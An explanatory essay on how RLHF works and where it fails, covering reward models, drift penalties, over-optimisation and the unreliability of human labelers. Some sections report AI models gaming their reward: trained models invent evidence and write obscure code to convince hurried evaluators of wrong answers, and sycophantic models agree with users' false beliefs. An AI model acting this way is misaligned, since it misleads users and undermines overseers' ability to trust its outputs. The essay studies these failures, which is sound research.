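The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its loss for each comparison is −log of the probability it gave to the worker's choice. Suppose the worker chose A, but the model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. Those scores give A a 38% chance of being chosen, so the loss is 0.97. The training software then adjusts the model to score answers like A higher and answers like B lower. Once A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31. Where workers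 disagree, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of workers who would choose it. If 75% would choose A, its score should be 1.1 higher than B's.

After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no worker has read. The rest of the training then needs little human labor, but most of the problems also begin at this stage.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

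In the last stage the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is not the score alone:

objective = average score − penalty weight × drift

Drift, which researchers call the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The software takes answers the model now writes, calculates how many times more likely each has become, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero for a model that hasn't changed, and about 0.69 if every answer it gives has become twice as likely. Without the penalty on drift, the model could start giving strange answers that the reward model overrates.

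The best trade-off between score and drift has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the starting point for their analysis. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score / penalty weight). In the example where 20% of answers are good and workers pick the good one 75% of the time, every good answer scores 1.1 more than every bad one. The results for an ideal reward model and ideal training are:

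| Penalty weight | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 98% |

The workers are still wrong about a quarter of mixed pairs, yet the model ends up giving a good answer almost every time. If the other 80% of answers all made the same mistake, lowering the temperature would only make that mistake more frequent, because it favours the most common answer. RLHF can make a rare answer the usual one if workers prefer it.

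### Summaries that judges preferred to human ones

The first strong evidence that a language model could outperform human writers in this way came from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and kept about 123,000 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned models to copy the human summaries, collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to those comparisons, and trained the models to score well on it.

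Judges preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer, which explained some of its lead, but after a correction for length judges still preferred them to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. They also gave 45% of its summaries full marks for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

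One of the posts is by a 20-year-old who is about to go on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. He summarized the post as a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", which would mislead most readers. The RLHF model wrote in its summary that it is his first ever date and that he is cycling to the beach.

The human standard in this example was also low, because the model beat Reddit users who summarized their own posts without pay, not professional editors. The judges came from the same pool of hired workers whose choices had trained the reward model, so a win partly means that the model had learned their taste. To limit the effect of this overlap, Stiennon and colleagues trained the workers closely. They found that workers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The models also wrote good summaries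 of news articles without any training on news, so they had learned more than how to summarize Reddit posts.

The experiment does not show whether choosing between summaries was a better use of the workers' time than writing them. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team could not afford to have workers spend the same time writing excellent summaries for a model to copy. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from RLHF and how much from the amount of careful human work.

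### InstructGPT

Two years later OpenAI applied the method to general requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, which gave a training set of about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For each of about 33,000 other prompts, they ranked four to nine of the model's answers. Ranking saves effort because putting nine answers in order settles 36 pairwise comparisons. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

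The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A more informative comparison is with a model of the same size that had learned only from the contractors' written answers. They preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time, which is a score gap of about 1 by the Bradley-Terry formula. A separate group of contractors who had not produced any training data showed similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the 40 contractors who trained it.

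InstructGPT was trained on both the written answers and the rankings, while the model it was compared with was trained only on the written answers. The 73% therefore measures what the ranking stage added, and is little evidence of whether an hour of ranking improves a model more than an hour of writing. The main comparisons were also between models, and Ouyang and colleagues did not set out to show that InstructGPT wrote better than its contractors. They report that it still made up facts, hedged at length over simple questions, and accepted false premises in questions. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it invented information 21% of the time, about half as often as GPT-3.

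### The gap between generating and verifying

RLHF's success is puzzling because the reward model gets all its information about workers' preferences from their comparisons, and people add nothing more when it scores the language model's new answers. It should be possible to skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, making the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A popular method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this.

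Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two routes lead to the same model under ideal conditions. The proof assumes that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of preferences, and that training always finds the best solution. But when they tried both routes on the Reddit summaries, with the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm, the route through a reward model won by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o.

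The researchers then tested three explanations for the difference. The one that survived is that a rule for recognising a good answer is often simpler than a rule for producing one, which is called the generation-verification gap. Another was that the new answers help simply by giving the model more to train on, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved performance. The third was that reward models benefit from a wider range of data, but the difference persisted when all the data came from a single model.

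Judging a route through a maze is easier than finding one. A judge only has to check that the route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while someone walking the maze has to know the right turn at every junction. A learner can pick up the rule for judging from a few examples of good and bad routes, but it would need examples from all over the maze to learn every turn. Once it has the rule, it can find the turns by trying routes and checking them, which takes computing time but no further human effort. On this account, the reward model narrows the search to the kinds of answer that some simple judge would rank highest, without adding any information.

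The advantage depends on three conditions. Judging an answer must be simpler than producing one. The reward model must be able to learn a simple rule from fewer examples than it needs for a complicated one. And comparisons must be scarce, because with an unlimited supply the language model could learn the right choice at each step directly.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether a reward model helps because judging is simpler than writing, by removing that difference in two ways. They asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and using a reward model then improved results by at most about 1 percentage point. They also replaced the judge with a formula that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Anyone who knew that text well enough to apply the formula could copy it, and the reward model gave no advantage. In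 ordinary summarising, however, a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked out the best ones about as well as a reward model of the same size as the writing model, which is what we would expect if judging is simpler.

This is good evidence about summaries, though it comes from small models and an AI judge. The team presents the theory as the one they failed to refute, which seems the right level of confidence. The theory is about what a model can learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so it would hold even if workers found judging as hard as writing. Where they find judging easier, their comparisons are also better, which adds a second advantage.

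### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model makes mistakes. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, a language model trained to get high scores from it will learn to give that kind of answer. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues saw it in their summaries. People liked the summaries more after light training, but liked them less as training got heavier, even though the predicted scores kept rising. In the end, people preferred the summaries that the reward model ranked lower.

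Measuring this properly would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

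The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. For this method they found:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the drift, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors catch up. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By the time d reaches 4 the score has fallen to 0.8, and at 5 the gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the curve has a similar shape but falls more gently:

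gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The team worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its prediction held when they tested it with 60,000.

Reward models make two kinds of error. The first is random. If random errors vary as much as real quality does, half of any rise in the reward model's score is real improvement and half is noise, which slows progress but can't make quality fall. The second kind can make quality fall, and it appears when training reaches answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may usually have been better in the workers' comparisons, so the reward model learns to score length highly, and it keeps doing so even when answers become longer than any the workers saw and too long for readers.

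Bigger reward models and more comparisons both raise the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. In these experiments, the penalty for drift had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A more promising remedy is to periodically collect comparisons on the model's latest answers and fit a new reward model, so that it is trained on the kind of answer it has to score. Their formula predicts that this raises quality, but they did not test it.

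Dropping the reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, and the formula that describes it in reinforcement learning fits them well too. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

How much would more comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a discouraging answer. They model the task as picking the best item from a random collection with the help of pairwise comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the amount of drift allowed, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as:

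√(the smaller of log M and K)

The formula contains a logarithm because the best of a large random group is only a little better than the best of a small one. The tallest of 10,000 men is typically about 9 centimetres taller than the tallest of 100. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the limit by about 12%. Doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that a company should let the model drift further only as its data grows, since drift beyond log M brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

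They tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the workers, and the formula fitted the results closely. It applies to comparisons chosen in advance among the starting model's answers. It does not cover repeated rounds, in which workers compare new answers from the model after it has improved. Such rounds are one reason companies keep workers on instead of hiring them once.

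### More convincing, no more correct

In these experiments the gold score was correct by definition. Real workers make errors, and a model can learn to exploit those too. Gao and colleagues say this is the main thing their set-up leaves out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of work by human evaluators.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The team recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to evaluate the reading answers, and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate the programs. Both tasks have known right answers, which the evaluators did not see. They had three minutes to judge a reading answer and ten to judge a program,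 and earned more for judging correctly.

The team trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model fitted to judgements of this task and the other using a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on chatbots' answers. The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which is close to what their evaluators did in practice.

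| Training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three after RLHF, but the models became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and came with evidence, some of it invented. One evaluator, shown made-up figures about the economics of academic publishing, wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The programs became harder to read, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on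 a few quick tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed them all.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs that fooled them, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't at fault either. When the team rewarded the models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, correctness went up and evaluators were fooled much less often.

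These models had seven billion parameters, and the reading model started from Llama 2, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. A stronger model can answer more questions correctly, but its wrong answers can presumably also be more convincing. The finding about measurement should still apply. A company that judges its model by the approval of hurried raters would have recorded a clear improvement in all three cases.

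### Sycophancy

Workers' preferences can also be biased, because people like it when others agree with them. Models trained on preferences tend to become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was praising users' bad ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

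Shapira and colleagues worked out when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For prompts in which the user holds such a belief, they divided the model's possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Light training will make the model agree more if the reward model gives the agreeing answers a higher average score than the correcting ones, and less if it gives them a lower one.

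Training can turn a mild preference among workers into a much stronger tendency in the model. Suppose the starting model goes along with the user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.5 more than corrections, which means that workers prefer agreement 62% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model agrees 41% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.25, it agrees 76% of the time. The increase is much smaller if the starting model rarely agrees with the mistake. At a penalty weight of 0.25, a model that starts at 1% would rise to about 7%.

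To find out how common such biases are, the team took factual questions and added a nudge towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

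*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that sycophancy is built into preference comparisons, because agreement looks like quality when a rater has to reduce a complicated judgement to one choice, and that no amount of preference data can remove it. More data from the same raters won't help, since Shapira and colleagues' analysis assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons and the bias remains. But the comparisons favoured the correction on most prompts, whereas one would expect them to favour agreement on nearly all of them if the format were to blame. The bias seems to come from what particular raters prefer on particular questions, and a company can change its raters or give them the means to check answers.

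Who wrote the prompt may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person rating the answers also asked the question, because that person probably shares any mistaken belief in it. Users who click a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions, as was John, who put his own questions to AI systems for Outlier. The Project Lily reviewers rate answers to strangers' questions. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly, but if it is right, contracted workers are a safer source of preferences than users, at least when they don't write their own prompts.

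A company can also correct the reward by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which would be 0.5 in the example above. However, the software must detect when an answer endorses a false belief, including through tone or omission, and training may lead the model to endorse false beliefs in ways the software misses.

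### What the judge can recognise

A model trained by RLHF can write better than any of the workers who rated its answers, but only until they can no longer tell which answer is better. The reward model pools many workers' choices, so it can be more consistent than any one worker, but like a majority vote, it keeps the mistakes that most of them share.

Once a model trained against a reward model reaches the limit of what workers can recognise, it can still raise its score by writing longer answers, sounding more confident, agreeing with the user or inventing statistics. Further training can therefore make it worse, whereas a model that perfectly copies its teachers levels off at their average. The people in charge may not notice the decline, since the same things that mislead the raters can mislead them.

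Workers are also limited to choosing among answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. If one answer in 10,000 is good, only about one random pair in 5,000 will include a good answer, so workers will rarely have the chance to pick it. RLHF therefore depends on pretraining and the written examples to make good answers common enough to appear in these pairs.

However, what a judge can recognise depends on their expertise, time and access to sources. Given two answers to a tax question, a worker with five minutes and no background in tax can tell which is clearer, while a tax lawyer with an afternoon and access to the legislation can tell which is right. Models trained on their choices would be very different, even though both people record the same kind of choice.

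## How reliable the workers' judgements are

Reward model training treats every recorded choice as a real judgement that one answer is better, including choices where the worker may have had no preference or copied a chatbot's verdict. The damage depends on how common such labels are and whether they all favour the same kind of answer.

### Swapped choices

In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect called choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, made a similar swap in the task used to train reward models.

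Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site where researchers hire participants, and asked each to pick the better chatbot answer in 20 pairs. Immediately after ten of these choices, Wu showed the participant one of the two answers, told them they had picked it, and asked why it was better. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had preferred an answer explaining that "morning star" refers to the planet Venus, which people came to associate with Lucifer. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, in which Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

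The 91% is not an error rate, because Wu's software recorded each choice before the swap and no company swaps its workers' choices. The swap was also hard to spot because the page showed only one answer, while professional platforms often show both. Some participants probably noticed a swap but did not object, since 40% showed some awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. In 69 of the 200 cases the explanation fitted the answer the participant had chosen, so it still partly reflected the original reason. In 42 cases it fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to fit either ("Good response. I like it"). The experiment is good evidence that a worker's written explanation does little to confirm the choice it comes with.

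The more important result for training from the same experiment is how often Wu's participants agreed with earlier workers. The pairs came from a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, which records one worker's choice for each pair. Wu's participants made the same choice 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its workers about 63% of the time.

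This looks close to guessing, but two people can agree rarely and still both be worth asking. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and the old and new workers each find it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 56.1% implies that workers pick the better answer about 67% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies about 75%. Judgements that are right two-thirds of the time give a weak signal, but training can use it. The calculation assumes that one answer in every pair is better, though some pairs surely differ only in matters of taste.

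### Reversing labels on purpose

To find out how many bad labels a reward model can tolerate, Wu reversed the recorded choice in some of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset. Wu then trained two small reward models on the altered dataset, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. The tests measured accuracy (how often the model gave the chosen answer the higher score) and margin (how much higher that score was on average).

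Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. A company that checks only accuracy might not notice the errors. The margin shrank much faster than accuracy, halving when Wu had reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which links choices to scores, explains how both can happen. If 90% of workers prefer answer A, its score should be 2.2 higher than B's. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, only 74% favour A, and the gap falls by about half, to 1.05. A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score.

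Smaller gaps weaken the next stage of training. Halving every gap has the same effect on the language model as doubling the penalty on drift, so the model moves less towards the answers that workers prefer. In principle a company could compensate by halving the penalty, so evenly spread, random errors are a fairly mild problem as long as there are plenty of labels.

Wu also used the reward models trained on partly reversed labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained without reversed labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and it vanished at 50%, when the labels carry no information. The 50% model still gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, and it had learned to score answers partly by their length.

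Wrong labels did the most damage on pairs that were nearly tied. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, the smaller reward model picked a different winner in 23% of the test pairs. When Wu instead reversed the 30% with the narrowest margins, the figure was 40%, almost as high as after reversing half of all labels at random. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close pairs.

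Workers seem to make more mistakes on close calls. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers labelled texts. Two workers picked at random were 10 percentage points more likely to disagree about a text if the study's own human coders had disagreed about it. The crowd workers agreed with those coders less often than AI models did.

But Wu's test of close calls is a worst case, because Wu reversed every one of them. A worker who can't tell which answer is better will pick the recorded winner about half the time. Commercial reward models are also larger, typically with 7 billion parameters or more, and the larger of Wu's two models tolerated more errors. On the other hand, the dataset contained mistakes before Wu added any.

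### One worker, two verdicts

Workers also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In the second dataset, which records how harmful people find various requests, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

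For three requests that each appeared in two wordings, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The consistency of ratings in the dataset of chatbot replies is less clear. In the main analysis, 20% of matched pairs differed by at least 15 points, but in an appendix that matches pairs more broadly, about 55% did.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave close to random answers because they had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from preferences that people build on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical material, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences built on the spot,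 four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They had to infer these causes from the material, so the proportions are rough. The distinction is still useful because a company should discard a non-attitude but may be able to get a steadier answer to a contested question by wording it better.

Ghafouri and colleagues say inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persist among people who passed attention checks and did well on clear cases. Another objection is that a score out of 100 is hard to repeat, but a person whose use of the scale drifts from day to day might still pick the same winner from a pair every time. This objection seems stronger than the first to the extent that companies rely on comparisons.

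The study's most quoted result concerns harm. For each of about 100 people, it tested whether their ratings on a single theme, such as privacy, varied less than a random selection of their ratings. It then split the group at the median for consistency. The more consistent half rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The study also simulated a company using five raters per request and letting the majority decide whether it was harmful. The headline figure is that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

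The 18.6% figure is probably too high. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%) when all five raters came from the consistent half of the workforce, and for 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% looks like these two counts added together. "Filtering" here also means dropping half the workforce rather than a few bad workers.

Even at 11%, the verdict on about one request in nine depends solely on which raters are chosen. The consistent raters were not necessarily right. The others were more permissive, which is an error only if it violates some standard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and personality barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a company can't use them to screen out such raters when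 hiring.

### Three psychiatrists

Labels can be unreliable even when specialists provide them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, self-harm and addiction. The psychiatrists gave each answer one to five points on eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of possible harm. They used written descriptions of the scores and practised together for 90 minutes before they began.

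Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. The study measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

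The psychiatrists agreed least about whether the chatbot had made its own limits clear. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for this quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they used different standards. The strict one gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied a clear standard with care. Averaging a 2 from one and a 4 from the other gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

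Raters disagreed most about answers where a mistake would be most dangerous. Their ratings differed from the panel's average by 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, by almost the same amount for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.46 points for answers about attention-deficit disorder.

Three psychiatrists trained in one country are a small sample. Each rated every answer only once, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency of the kind that Ghafouri and colleagues found. Differences in strictness also lower the measured agreement. If one rater always gives a point less than another, agreement is low even though both would rank the answers identically and make the same choices if a company asked them to compare answers. Agreement also looks low when the answers are about equally good, because there is little real difference to detect.

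Expertise can resolve disagreements that come from ignorance. A pharmacist, for example, can settle whether a dose is lethal. But psychiatrists may still disagree about how firmly a chatbot should warn a suicidal user, who might then close the chat, because the answer depends partly on what each psychiatrist thinks such a chatbot is for. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice together would help, since agreeing would require one expert to give up a defensible way of working. Their study did not compare experts with ordinary workers, so it is not evidence that experts agree less than other people.

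### Workers who use AI, and one who chose bad answers

All these studies assume that the participants were trying. Companies forbid contracted workers from using AI to do their work, but some workers do it anyway. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 contractors. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that doing so is the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

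Other contractors have the job of catching workers who use AI to do their tasks. An internal document tells these reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to explain their suspicions, because that would help offenders avoid detection. The reviewers look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, reported sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

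Such accounts show that both things happen, but not how often. The sources are few and anonymous, and people with a grievance may be readier to talk to a reporter. Dismissals count only the workers whom reviewers caught, so they leave out a careful worker who rewords a chatbot's answer and waits ten minutes before submitting it.

Better figures on AI use exist for the paid online tasks that academic researchers commission. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used AI to write text, and another study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using it for open questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through such tasks had noticed at least one worker using AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which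 suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey said they had used AI to answer parts of it.

These figures don't apply directly to AI companies' contractors, who are often better paid and more closely watched. They also come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most time, and a worker who only has to click on the better of two answers has less reason to use a chatbot.

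### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

A careless worker and a worker who consults a chatbot may make the same number of mistakes, but they do different amounts of damage. Suppose several workers score an answer out of 100. Each score is off partly because of the worker's own random error, of typical size σ, and partly because of a bias b that all the workers share. If n workers score the answer, their average is typically off by:

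√(b² + σ² / n)

Adding workers shrinks only the second term. With σ at 20 points:

| Workers | Typical error with no shared bias | Typical error with a shared bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |

Companies often pay for only one label per pair of answers, so they cannot average several workers' judgements of the same pair. Training the reward model on thousands of similar pairs averages the labels instead. This mostly cancels out random mistakes, but the reward model still learns preferences that most workers share, such as one for long answers.

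The saboteur is therefore less of a threat than the story suggests. If workers normally pick the better answer 75% of the time, and one in a hundred of them starts deliberately picking the answer that seems worse, overall accuracy falls to 74.5%. Workers' use of AI is more dangerous when it is equally common, because workers who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes.

### Working out whom to trust

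The simplest check is to ask workers the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest including repeated items in 5% to 8% of each worker's tasks, which they estimate would add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. Repeating items exposes workers who answer at random, but not those who are consistently wrong.

Another approach estimates each worker's reliability during training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for tasks with a fixed list of possible labels. They give each worker a reliability β between 0 and 1, and assume that the worker gives a good label with that probability and otherwise picks at random from the K options:

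chance of a label = β × model's probability for it + (1 − β) / K

Suppose the options are toxic, neutral and healthy, and a worker labels a comment healthy when the model gives that only a 5% chance. If the worker's β is 0.9, the formula gives this label a chance of about 8%. Because the label was unlikely, training moves the model noticeably towards it. If β is 0.1, the formula gives the label a chance of about 30%, because it treats the worker as mostly guessing, and training hardly moves the model. The software adjusts the model and every worker's β together. It can do this without being given the right answers because careful workers' labels fit a common pattern, unlike random ones.

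On three sets of real crowd labels, the method beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4% with a single label per comment. Majority voting sometimes lowered accuracy. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 66.6% because bad workers outvoted good ones.

However, the researchers had built these pools from the best and worst workers in each dataset, so the method would probably help less with an ordinary workforce. It made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, which came from trained raters of similar quality. It also helped less when mistakes followed a pattern. In simulations with one good worker and two poor ones, the largest model gained 17 points if the poor workers guessed at random, but only 5 if each made the same kind of mistake every time.

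Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the idea to comparisons of chatbot answers. Their software estimates how often each worker picks the better answer, infers the likely winner of each pair, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable workers agree. It also treats more pairs as ties, which it leaves out of training. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 workers, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%.

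They combined this with three training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), and tested the resulting models on standard sets of prompts. Of 36 results, 32 improved and four got slightly worse. With DPO, one model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 on difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most gains were no larger than that, though one method that had done very badly on contested data recovered by up to 20 points. The models had at most eight billion parameters.

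Both methods assume that each question has one right label. Software using them would have to treat the three psychiatrists' disagreement over warnings as a sign that at least one of them was unreliable, and would probably give the least weight to the strict one, who disagreed with the other two.

### What makes a label wrong

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that we must decide what the workers are there to do before we can say which labels are errors. They may be extending the company's judgement to cases its staff have no time for. They may be giving evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, like a jury or a small parliament, to decide how the chatbot should behave. The table applies these three models to four of Coyne's examples.

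| Workers' role | Example | What makes a label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the company's judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The company would have chosen differently |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | The facts are otherwise |
| Evidence about a community's view | Is it offensive to repeat swear words from a song? | It misrepresents what the community thinks |
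| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Disagreement alone never does, though an unfair selection of workers can undermine the result |

Companies have chosen different roles for their workers, often without saying so. OpenAI's InstructGPT team said it was aligning the model to its own preferences, and it favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Selecting for agreement makes sense if workers extend the company's judgement. Anthropic's researchers, in work published the same year, did not select workers for agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as treating them as witnesses.

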